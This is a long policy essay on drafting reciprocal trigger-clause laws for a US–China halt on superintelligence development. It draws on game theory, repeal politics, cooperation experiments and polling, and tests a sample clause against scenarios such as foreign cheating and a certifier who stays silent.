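Game theorists have proved that conditional commitments can solve the prisoner's dilemma, under strong assumptions. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. Both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so both cooperate.

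If both countries use this program, both halt and each gets 4. If one country submits a different program, the texts don't match, so the other country's program races and the deviating country gets at most 2. Neither gains by changing its program, even though the game is played only once. This outcome requires a conditional rule. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

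Tennenholtz also proved that such an equilibrium can produce any payoffs possible in the game, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure whatever the other did. In the example, each country can secure 2 by racing. The possible outcomes therefore include both countries halting, both racing, and a lopsided deal in which China always halts and the United States halts with a probability of one half, which gives the United States 4.5 and China exactly 2. The theorem shows that a fair halt can be stable, but not that countries will choose one.

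Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the result to many kinds of commitment devices, including agents and contracts, and let each player decline to commit. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but fight tough ones. If the lawyers know each other's types, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, because switching to a tough lawyer would only provoke a fight.

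Their paper also explains why conditional promises can go wrong. If both players promise to match whatever the other does, they could keep those promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. Two laws that each take effect only after the other does are deadlocked by the same problem. The remedy is to condition each promise on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A trigger clause follows this rule if it counts a foreign law that has been enacted, even while that law is dormant.

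Tennenholtz's solution requires identical texts, so two countries with the same aims but differently worded laws would end up racing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used programs that look for a mathematical proof about how the other will behave, and these can cooperate without having identical texts. The legal equivalent would be closer to checking whether two laws have the same effect than whether they have the same wording.

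All of these results assume that each side can read the rule that will actually govern the other's conduct. That holds for programs, which do what their text specifies and stay as submitted, but not for states. A statute works only through officials, who may have secret orders, as Napoleon's did when France claimed to have revoked its trade decrees. A legislature can also amend a law after a rival state has read it and acted on it.

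Kalai and colleagues left open what commitment devices can achieve if the other side can't fully observe them. They cite earlier studies of players who secretly use an agent. Some found that this could not change the outcome, and others found that it could. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better than today's players at showing each other their inner workings. Governments have no equivalent of source code to publish. Inspections and published regulations help, but they show what a country is doing now, not what it will do after an election.

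Openness can also make a commitment less credible. Martin is right that foreigners can learn from a legislature's debates, but they may learn that the law passed by one vote and that the opposition has promised to repeal it.

### What makes repeal expensive

In the United States, Senate rules let 41 senators block most bills, including repeals, though a majority could change those rules. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and they had promised for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Their last attempt that summer failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then, millions of people had insurance under the law and stood to lose it.

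A law is less likely to last when its costs fall on a well-organized group. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged the better-off among them for it. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. A halt law's costs would fall on a few very rich companies, while its benefits would be spread across everyone, so this example suggests the American law would need organized defenders.

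A president can also stop enforcing a law that is still in force. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times. Chinese leaders followed the case closely because it concerned a Chinese company, and they could reasonably conclude that an American statute binds a president only if someone can make him enforce it.

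Repeal is easier in Britain, where no Parliament can bind a later one and a government with a majority in the Commons can normally pass a repeal within a year or so, even if the House of Lords objects. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was meant to stop prime ministers from calling elections when it suited them, and it required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early one. When Boris Johnson couldn't get two-thirds in October 2019, his government passed a short Act that set an election date, which needed only a simple majority and became law within three days.

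British governments can also fail to meet a legal duty without repealing the law that imposes it. A 2015 Act requires ministers to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. The government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, and the Act obliged it only to explain the shortfall to Parliament.

A British halt law would probably be safer from repeal if Britain had also promised another country by treaty to keep it, because it would then have more to lose by repealing the law. In 2022 the government introduced a bill to override part of its agreement with the European Union on Northern Ireland. The EU took legal action, and the government dropped the bill in 2023 after negotiating new terms.

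In China, the leadership faces almost no formal obstacles if it wants to repeal a law. In February 2018 the Communist Party proposed removing the two-term limit on the presidency, which had been in the constitution since 1982. The National People's Congress approved the change two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2. In late 2022 the government abandoned most of its strict COVID controls within weeks, although Xi Jinping had defended them at a Party congress that October.

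Some Chinese commitments can still have value. Some scholars think that senior officials in an authoritarian state can punish a leader who backs down, as voters do in a democracy. A ban that Xi had personally championed would be embarrassing to reverse while he remained in power. But foreigners would find it hard to judge how much such pressure mattered, so it would do little to reassure a rival. The more visible consequences of repeal for China would be abroad, such as losing access to AI services or releasing American laboratories from their ban.

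### When a condition weakens a law, and when it strengthens it

A conditional law binds a country least before it takes effect. A plain ban causes losses that rivals can see from the first day, as laboratories close projects and researchers leave. A law still waiting for its condition to be met requires no sacrifice to pass and gives no one an interest in defending it, and a legislature can quietly repeal it in a minor provision of a budget bill.

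A drafter can restore some credibility to a conditional law by making part of it burdensome from the start. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argues that institutions commit countries only weakly because they can impose only limited penalties on members who break the rules, but that the burden of joining can still show which countries are serious. The early registration and inspection of computing clusters proposed above would be such a burden. A government that only wanted to look willing would have little reason to accept it.

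A plain ban is also stronger if both countries fear catastrophe more than they want to win. With the first set of payoffs, China gets 4 by joining an American ban and 3 by exploiting it, so the United States could halt first and expect China to follow. A condition would only add delay and a risk of error. But the United States would have to be confident about China's payoffs, which Chinese leaders would have reason to misstate.

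If a country does best by racing alone, the conditional law is stronger than a plain ban, because China would get 5 by racing while the United States obeyed the ban. A plain ban is also hard to keep. While China races, the United States gets 0 under the ban and could get 2 by repealing it, and the pressure to repeal grows every month. Chinese leaders who expected a repeal would wait for it. With a trigger clause, an American government would face that pressure only if the ban took effect by mistake.

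Once a conditional law has taken effect, it can be harder to abandon than an unconditional one. If China's ban depends on the American one, repealing the American ban would bring back Chinese competition, and American companies lobbying for repeal would have to explain why racing China again is better than not racing at all. Repealing an unconditional ban would not bring back that competition if China had halted for its own reasons.

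## What experiments show about conditional cooperation

In the previous section's payoff examples, each government chose whatever benefited it most. People in experiments are often less selfish. Many will give up money for a group if the others do too, and economists call them conditional cooperators. Experimenters have also tested rules much like trigger clauses, with students in place of governments.

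### A round of the public goods game

In the public goods game, four people each get 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore earns 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for its contributor, so someone who cares only about money gives nothing.

If the four members give 4, 6, 8 and 5 tokens, the project holds 23 tokens and pays each of them 9.2. The person who gave 4 ends the round with 25.2 tokens, and the one who gave 8 ends with 21.2. If all four had given everything, each would have 32, and if nobody had given anything, each would have 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which a member who keeps all 20 tokens while the others give everything finishes with 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

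Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran this game once with 44 students in Zurich. Each student chose a contribution and filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw picked one member of each group whose table would count, and the contributions the other three had chosen determined which line applied. Any line could cost a student real money, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Economists call this the strategy method.

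Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted no clear pattern. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave less than the others, and only about 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

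The sample of 44 was small, but the pattern has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type. They made up roughly three in five people, and free riders roughly one in five. Very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

The label "conditional cooperator" can cover people who consistently give less than others, though. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports an online survey of 265 people in Hungary, most of them students, in which 80 percent counted as conditional cooperators under the 2001 definition. That definition includes anyone whose giving rises with the others', even someone who always gives half as much. Under a stricter scheme, about 61 percent always at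 least matched the others and about 24 percent consistently gave less. The respondents were not paid, and nearly half got a question about the payoffs wrong, so the exact shares are doubtful. Under the 2001 definition, a government could count as a conditional cooperator even if it always answered a foreign ban with a slightly weaker one.

The same person may also cooperate in one game and not in another. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people respond to a first player's move in eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Few returned cooperation in all eight. People returned cooperation more often when cheating would gain them less and when it would hurt the first player more. If governments behave similarly, they will become less willing to match a halt as superintelligence gets closer and the gain from racing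 alone grows.

### Why cooperation runs down

When groups play many rounds, contributions usually start at a little under half the tokens and then fall. The tables in the Zurich experiment suggest why. Suppose three members of a group each start by giving 10 tokens and then give 90 percent of what the other members gave on average in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three each give 6 tokens in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 1.3 in the fifth. If the free rider is replaced by a fourth person like the other three, contributions fall more slowly, but each member is still down to 3.9 tokens by the tenth round.

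Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation in an experiment published in 2010. They had 140 students fill in tables and then play ten rounds in groups that changed each time. They concluded that contributions fell mainly because most people prefer to give somewhat less than others do. The groups moved towards giving nothing even though selfish people were a minority.

Strong reciprocity can make cooperation fall faster. *Reciprocity or community* (2021) compares students in the United States and Iceland. The Americans cut their contributions more sharply after meeting free riders, and they cooperated less overall. Two countries are too few to show that the sharper cuts caused the lower cooperation, but the result is a warning for suspension clauses. If each government answers a small lapse by the other with a slightly larger relaxation of its own halt, both halts could gradually end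 without either government deciding to race. The suspension clause proposed earlier limits this risk by fixing the size and end date of the relaxation.

Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, argues that voluntary cooperation is fragile unless people can communicate, punish free riders or choose to group with other cooperators. In a review of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment promoted cooperation more in societies where people trust each other. The United States and China would be relying on punishment without much trust between them.

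### Refunds and bonuses

A trigger clause is a form of assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. Crowdfunding websites use the same idea when they refund backers if a project misses its target.

Suppose five people have 55 tokens each, and each will receive 50 more if the group contributes at least 125 in total. If everyone gives an equal share of 25, each ends up 25 tokens better off. A person who gives 25 may lose them if the others hold back, but a refund when the group falls short would leave that person with the original 55.

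But even with a refund, people may hope that others will contribute. If the other four contribute 125 tokens between them, the fifth person gets 50 without contributing. A refund also does not rule out the bad outcome in which nobody contributes, because one person with 55 tokens cannot reach the target alone and gains nothing by trying.

In 1999 Cadsby and Maynes found that a refund rule helped groups reach their target, especially when the target was high. Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000) pooled earlier threshold experiments, ran their own, and found that people gave more when the project was worth more relative to its cost. That ratio is 2 in the example, where the project costs 125 tokens and gives the group 250. A halt law can do little to change the ratio, which depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is.

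In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign and the project fails, the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed. Suppose all five people must sign and pay 25 tokens each, and the bonus is 5 tokens. Someone who signs gains 25 if the other four sign and 5 if any of them refuses. Someone who refuses gains nothing either way, so signing is better whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, they all sign and the organizer never pays the bonus.

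The argument is weaker if only four signatures are needed. The four signers would then each pay 31.25 tokens and gain 18.75, while the fifth person would gain 50 by staying out. Each person would prefer to be the one who stays out, and they may fail to agree on who that is.

Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas have tested refund bonuses in several laboratory studies, including one with Tabarrok published in 2021. In that study, the share of projects that reached their target rose by half or more with bonuses, and offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone.

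For a halt, someone would have to provide the bonus after the agreement had already failed. If too few countries enacted bans, the United States could promise to give money or market access to those that had. Chips would be a poor bonus because the recipients would be free to use them to race to build superintelligence. The bonus would also have to be large enough to matter to the government receiving it, which is probably feasible for a country such as the UAE but not for China.

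### Letting each player name a number

In a 2018 article, Johannes Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler tested a rule they had designed that lets each player set their own condition for contributing. Each player sends a message such as "I will contribute if at least three of us do". The rule then finds the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied and makes its members contribute.

Suppose four countries each set a condition for halting superintelligence development. A will halt if at least two countries do, including itself. B and C will halt if at least three do, and D will not halt under any conditions. A, B and C then all halt, since three is enough for each of them. If B and C had required all four countries, D would have had a veto and nobody would have halted, even though A needed only one partner.

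In a later version by Oechssler, Reischmann and Andis Sofianos, players could also choose how much to give. In the laboratory, almost two-thirds of the outcomes were efficient, meaning that no one could have gained without someone else losing. Contributions were also significantly higher than in the ordinary game. The rule worked partly because the game was repeated, so a player who asked for too much could lower the demand in the next round. A legislature might take years to do the same, so a halt law should include the lower demand from the start, as the earlier clause does by dropping the requirement for a third country after two years.

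### Experiments closer to treaties

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let groups of four set up an organization that would force its members to contribute. Players first chose whether to join, and the organization then formed only if everyone who had joined agreed. Most organizations that formed included all four players. Players often refused to form an organization of three, even when the three would have earned more with it than without it, apparently because they did not want the fourth to benefit without contributing.

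Anke Gerber, Jakob Neitzel and Philipp Wichardt compared participation rules in 2013. Requiring everyone to join worked best, since nobody could then benefit from staying out. A weaker requirement did not make it easier to form an institution, although they had expected that it might.

This evidence supports a clause that names every country whose absence would ruin the halt, but it doesn't support a long list. Players in the laboratory lost money within minutes when someone refused, whereas some of the states holding up the nuclear test ban treaty have little to lose by waiting.

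In a 2012 experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people cooperate when they don't know exactly how much is needed to prevent a danger. Groups of ten could prevent a large loss to every member if their total contributions reached a threshold. When players knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups succeeded. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, contributions fell sharply and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a follow-up, cooperation returned only when the range for the threshold was narrow.

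AI developers face the less favorable version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game, in which the danger point is unknown, because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a superintelligence. A government that thinks the danger starts at 10²⁸ operations will see little harm in its own training run of 10²⁷. A law can instead set a known limit, such as 10²⁶ operations, which a country has either crossed or not. The limit would be partly arbitrary, and governments would still argue over where to set it. But a limit in matching laws would be binding, unlike the pledges in the game.

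Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) asked what a group should negotiate about. In some groups, each member made an individual commitment. In others, members negotiated one minimum contribution for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all. The common minimum produced more cooperation, even though members differed in their costs and gains from cooperating.

In the four-person game, a player who gives one more token alone gets back 0.4. If the player instead raises the common minimum by one token, all four give one more and the player gets back 1.6. When the lowest proposal applies to everyone, nobody loses by proposing the full 20 tokens.

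A common limit on training runs would work similarly, since a country that asked for a stricter limit would know that its rival had to accept it too. The comparison is weaker when the countries start from different positions. A limit that only American companies had reached would restrict the United States and leave China free to catch up.

### What voters want from other countries

In democracies, governments answer to voters. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries about reciprocity on climate change. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use if, and only if, other countries did so. Respondents were much more willing to punish polluting countries by other means, such as economic sanctions and public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

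Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer (2019) told people in the United States and China about other countries' failures to meet their climate commitments, but this did little to reduce support for the Paris Agreement. However, when Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in four Western countries to choose between possible climate agreements, respondents preferred those with more participating countries. Voters may therefore want other countries to join without wanting their own to stop cooperating when others fail to meet their commitments.

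If the same is true of AI, voters would find an export condition easier to support than a suspension clause. But climate change is an imperfect guide, because burning coal gives China some trade advantage, while some voters expect superintelligence to give it military control of the world.

### Polls on an AI pause

No pollster seems to have asked whether the same proposal for a halt gains or loses support when China joins, which is what a drafter most needs to know. Recent polls ask about a halt without mentioning other countries, or ask people to weigh safety against staying ahead of China.

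Support for an AI pause is high when the poll question doesn't mention China. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the superintelligence bill by Sanders and Casar, and 68 percent were in favor and 25 percent against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67 percent supported and 16 percent opposed a pause on systems that outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place.

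Public support for AI rules or caution stays fairly high when the question mentions the US lead in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Both polls asked about rules or caution, which are much milder than a ban. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, and 9 percent put speed first.

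Many Americans still care about competing with China. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, while slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China also slows down, so a reciprocal halt might appeal to these people, but the poll didn't include that option.

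The poll question closest to reciprocity comes from a 2024 AI Policy Institute survey, reported by TIME. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building very powerful AI, and 23 percent wanted it to race. The result resembles Tingley and Tomz's finding on climate, in that the most popular answer was to put pressure on other countries.

If 68 percent already support a plain ban, a trigger clause can win over at most the other 32 percent, and it could lose supporters who don't want to wait for China. But people answering a poll hear no opposing campaign. If industry spent heavily on arguing that China would win, support for a plain ban could fall much more than support for a conditional one.

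A pollster could test this cheaply by randomly assigning 1,500 people to three equal groups. One group would hear about a ban, another about a ban that starts only when China adopts one, and the third about a ban that continues even though China has refused to adopt one. A difference in support of about six points or more between groups of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance. The pollster could then give everyone the strongest argument from each side and ask again.

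### From students to governments

The small number of countries that matter most is an advantage. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated populations that play in groups of different sizes and in which successful strategies spread. In one setting, with groups of four, about 96 percent of players ended up as conditional cooperators. With groups of 16, players who never cooperate were the largest type, and cooperation fell to about 5 percent. The simulation has no elections, diplomacy or secrecy, so it is weak evidence of how two particular governments would behave, but it supports starting with a short list of countries.

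The comparison with governments is weakest on secrecy. In almost all of these experiments, a computer records what everyone contributed, so players can't pretend to have contributed more than they did. A government, however, can enact a ban, collect whatever its rivals offer in return, and secretly continue the work at a military site. Refunds and bonuses don't prevent this kind of cheating, because they protect people who contribute when others openly refuse.

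Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) ran an experiment in which, in some groups, a member who had contributed would sometimes appear to the others not to have done so. Being able to punish free riders helped groups when everyone could see contributions accurately, but it left these groups worse off than if nobody could punish. Very severe punishment only brought them back to about where they would have been without any. False alarms under a halt could do the same, because governments that had cooperated would be punished and have less reason to continue. The experiment was a mild test because its errors were random, whereas a government with a secret program would be trying to deceive.

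Governments also can't be refunded as fully as participants in an experiment. An experimenter can return every token, but a country that halts for a year because of a false certification cannot get that year back. The mechanisms therefore work best before the ban starts, when the laws are dormant and the only harm from waiting is delay. Once the ban starts, the halt depends much more on inspection than on the willingness to reciprocate that these experiments measure.

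## A sample clause tested against likely events

In a laboratory game, a computer applies the rules immediately and impartially, but a halt law depends on officials and judges. They have only the law's wording to go by, and some of them will want it to fail.

### What drafting offices advise

Government lawyers who draft legislation dislike conditions of this kind. New Zealand's *Guidance on commencement clauses* describes a start date that depends on an independent event, such as a treaty's entry into force, as "generally not advisable", because people may not know whether the event has happened. In Australia, the federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 1.3 Commencement provisions* (2025) requires drafters to get their head drafter's approval for such a provision, which may also have to require the minister to announce the start date.

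Drafters in both countries also want to limit how long a law can wait to start. Australia's usual deadlines date from the late 1980s, when senators criticized the government for failing to bring Acts into force for years. A law that misses its deadline can start automatically, or the drafter can write that "the provisions are repealed on that day". The New Zealand guidance recommends always setting a backstop date when ministers choose the start date, since a government that no longer supports an Act could otherwise thwart Parliament by never starting it.

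OPC has no standard wording for a provision that should start even if the uncertain event never happens, because it is "hard to think of an example" in which anyone would want that. Legislators who fear superintelligence no matter who builds it would want such a provision, so they will have to write their own wording.

Two smaller drafting conventions affect the clause's wording. American drafters use "shall" to impose a duty, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). The UK Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) tells drafters to avoid "shall" and suggests stating a rule's effect before its conditions.

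### The American version

The clause below is an invented example. It assumes an Act in which section 2 bans developing superintelligence, section 3 limits the size of training runs, and section 4 requires companies to register large computing clusters and admit inspectors. Part 1 of Schedule 1 names China, and Part 2 starts empty. Schedule 2 is the checklist proposed earlier for judging a foreign ban, minus the item on enforcement. Schedule 3 sets a higher limit on training runs than section 3 does.

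> "(a) START.—Section 4 takes effect on the date of enactment of this Act. Sections 2 and 3 take effect on the 60th day after every country in Part 1 of Schedule 1 has qualified.
>
> (b) QUALIFYING.—A country qualifies when the Secretary of Commerce publishes a finding that it has enacted a law that meets every item in Schedule 2, and that the law is in force or would be if sections 2 and 3 took effect.
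>
> (c) DUTY TO DECIDE.—Within 90 days after a country in Schedule 1 publishes a law prohibiting the development of superintelligence, the Secretary shall publish a finding on each item in Schedule 2, with reasons. If the Secretary has published no finding by the 180th day, the country qualifies on that day.
>
> (d) REVIEW.—Within 90 days after sections 2 and 3 take effect, and every six months after that, the Secretary shall publish a finding, with reasons, on whether each country in Part 1 is enforcing its law.
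>
> (e) SUSPECTED BREACH.—If a review or at least two independent kinds of evidence indicate that a country in Part 1 is not enforcing its law, the Secretary shall publish a notice of suspected breach and ask the country to admit inspectors within 30 days. Sections 2 and 3 continue to apply in the meantime.
>
> (f) SUSPENSION.—(1) If the country refuses inspectors or they confirm the breach, the limit in Schedule 3 replaces the limit in section 3 for 90 days. The Secretary shall renew that period if new evidence shows that the breach continues.
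>
> (2) From the 30th day after sections 2 and 3 take effect, section 3 does not apply while any country in Part 1 has no such law in force.
>
> (3) Sections 2 and 4 continue to apply, and no person may publish a model trained under this subsection.
>
> (g) REINSTATEMENT.—Section 3 applies in full when the reason for a suspension ends, and no later than seven days after the Secretary finds that there was no breach. A foreign suspension made in response to one under subsection (f) does not count against that country if it ends no later than the one under subsection (f).
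>
> (h) OTHER COUNTRIES.—While section 3 is in effect, the Secretary shall add to Part 2 of Schedule 1 any country in which a person is training an AI system above the limit in section 3. From the 60th day after a country is added, no person may export advanced AI chips to it until it qualifies. Only an Act of Congress may add a country to Part 1.
>
> (i) EXPIRY.—Sections 2 and 3 expire on January 1, 2031, if they have not taken effect before that date.
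>
> (j) SEVERABILITY.—If a court holds a condition in subsection (a) or (b) invalid, sections 2 and 3 have no effect."

The renewal rule in subsection (f) replaces the vote of Congress in the earlier suspension clause, because a slow Congress could force American laboratories back under the full limit while China was still cheating. The rule follows a power in ControlAI's British draft, which lets a minister renew an emergency order against a developer for up to six months at a time, but only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons.

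Subsection (j), on severability, is unusual. Hussey and Forstater (1995), in *House Legislative Counsel's Manual on Drafting Style*, consider severability clauses unnecessary unless they specify which provisions fall if a key one is struck down. A conditional ban needs that detail, because a court that struck out only the condition would leave American laboratories under an unconditional ban that Congress never intended.

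### The Westminster version

A British version would need different wording in five places.

| Provision | British wording |
|---|---|
| (a) Start | "Section 4 comes into force on the day on which this Act is passed." |
| (c) Duty to decide | "The Secretary of State must publish a finding on each item in Schedule 2, with reasons." |
| (i) Expiry | "Sections 2 and 3 expire on 1 January 2031 if they are not in force before that date, unless the House of Commons has resolved to keep them for one more year. The House may pass a further resolution before that year ends." |
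| (j) Severability | Omit |
| Schedule 1, Part 1 | "The United States and China" |

The most important change is to the expiry rule, because a vote of one chamber cannot extend an American law. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the British version does not need subsection (j). "Takes effect" becomes "comes into force" and "shall" becomes "must" throughout.

### The rival enacts a ban but does not enforce it

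Suppose China publishes a ban on 1 March 2028 that meets every item in Schedule 2. The Secretary certifies it on 20 May, and the American ban takes effect on 19 July. China's ban also takes effect, but Chinese inspectors never visit a laboratory.

The relevant test in subsection (d) is whether China "is enforcing its law". The Secretary must decide this by 17 October, and a negative answer leads to a notice of suspected breach. If China refuses inspectors, the higher limit applies from 16 November to 14 February 2029, and for longer if new evidence shows that nothing has changed.

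By then, American laboratories would have spent 120 days under the full limit, about two-thirds of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. A drafter could shorten the first review to 45 days, but Chinese inspectors would have had little time to work, so an honest government could fail the test.

Under the data center bill's weaker test, China's unenforced law would pass every year.

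### Both laws wait

If China's law took effect only "when the American prohibition is in force", and the American law took effect only when China's was in force, neither ban would ever start.

Subsection (b) avoids this by counting a law that "would be in force but for a condition that sections 2 and 3 would satisfy by taking effect". The American ban starts on the 60th day after China qualifies, which meets China's condition, so only one of the two laws has to be well drafted.

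The country with the better-worded law has to stop first. Chinese officials might take weeks to certify the American ban, or never do so. Subsection (f)(2) reduces this risk, because the American limit on training runs stops applying after 30 days if China's law is still not in force. If the two governments published their findings on the same day, neither would have to stop first.

The two-country clause suggested earlier also made the American start date depend on China's own certification. The sample omits that condition because an official in Beijing could use it to stall both bans by doing nothing. OPC similarly advises its drafters that if one law is to start with another, they should link it to the other law's start, not to the proclamation meant to start that law, because "the Proclamation may never be made".

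### The certifier stays silent

A Secretary who opposes the ban might receive the Chinese law and publish nothing. The last sentence of subsection (c) covers this case. If China published its law on 1 March 2028, the law would qualify on 28 August without any finding, and the American ban would start on 27 October.

To prevent that, the Secretary has to publish a refusal that answers every item on the checklist. The answers may still be dishonest, but Congress and the press can compare them with the Chinese text, and a court can review the refusal if someone has standing to sue.

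If the Secretary said nothing, a worthless Chinese law could also bring the ban into force. But the Secretary would have had six months to publish a refusal, so this would happen only if the Secretary was very careless or wanted the ban.

The softer default raised earlier would start the American ban only after China's had been in force for six months. Neither ban would start if China's law required the American one to take effect first.

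Under the usual British wording, such as the provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Commencement* (2022), a minister who did nothing would miss no deadline, and the ban would not come into force.

### An accusation of cheating proves false

Suppose satellite images and a former employee's statement suggest a secret training run in China. These are two independent kinds of evidence, so the Secretary publishes a notice. China admits inspectors on day 20, and they find an ordinary data center. American laboratories remain under the ban throughout, because sections 2 and 3 "continue to apply in the meantime".

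The outcome is worse if China has complied with the limit but turns inspectors away to protect military secrets. The higher limit then applies from day 30. If China relents and the Secretary finds on day 50 that there was no breach, the full limit returns by day 57. In those 27 days, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly enough for a run of 10²⁶.

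The clause stops the company from publishing the resulting model but not from keeping it. A drafter could require the company to delete the model if the accusation proved false. Under a similar rule in ControlAI's draft, a court must normally order the destruction of models it confiscates from convicted developers. The company would object that it had broken no law, and its researchers would still remember what they had learned.

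Under wording like that of the 1992 nuclear test law, the United States might have treated the accusation as proof, which would have lifted its ban until Congress passed a new one.

### An unnamed country starts a large project

Suppose that in 2029 a company in Brazil begins a training run above the limit, and Brazil is not listed in either part of Schedule 1. Subsection (h) requires the Secretary to add Brazil to Part 2. Brazil then loses access to American chips after 60 days unless it passes a qualifying ban first.

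The American ban does not change, because only Congress can add a country to Part 1. If the president could do so, one who disliked the ban could add a country that was certain to refuse, then use its refusal to prevent the ban from starting or to suspend the limit on training runs.

Two common wordings would do worse. Under the 1992 wording, the Brazilian run would end the American ban, while a fixed list alone would not require the Secretary to respond.

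Legislators who fear losing a race may find the response too mild. If the Brazilian project looked likely to succeed, they would want Brazil in Part 1, which would require a vote. The export ban would also not affect chips Brazil already had.

### A new government wants out

A president who takes office in January 2029 and wants to end the ban needs Congress to repeal it, because the clause gives the President no power to waive section 2, and an accusation against China can only raise or remove the limit on training runs. A common weaker wording, in which the President may waive the Act "in the national interest", would let the new president end the ban without Congress.

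The President could still abuse the accusation process. The Secretary could collect weak evidence of two kinds, demand access to a military site that China was sure to refuse, and repeat this whenever the limit returned. American laboratories might then work under the higher limit for most of the President's term. The drafter could let China offer a neutral inspection team instead, so that a refusal would count only if China rejected both options.

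If the ban has not started, the clause makes leaving much easier. The Secretary can publish a refusal, and the President can then wait for sections 2 and 3 to expire in 2031. A drafter can prevent this by replacing "expire" with "take effect" in subsection (i), but many of the legislators who wanted the condition would then vote against the Act.

In Britain, where repeal is easier, requiring a year's notice before repeal would not help, because the repealing Act could also remove the requirement.

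### What no wording solves

- **A secret project that leaves no evidence.** Every remedy in the clause begins with a review or a suspicion. Inspectors and intelligence agencies might find a hidden cluster, but better drafting would not.

- **A dishonest finding.** The Secretary can be made to answer each question on the checklist but not to answer it truthfully, and a court might well defer to the answer.

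- **A president who does not enforce the ban.** The clause imposes no penalty on a government that ignores violations. Congress could let companies that obey the ban sue a rival that breaks it. That would help only while some of them still wanted the ban to hold.

- **A very fast breakthrough.** After a notice of suspected breach, China can take up to 30 days to answer, and a laboratory close to superintelligence might finish it in that time. A shorter wait would not rule that out.
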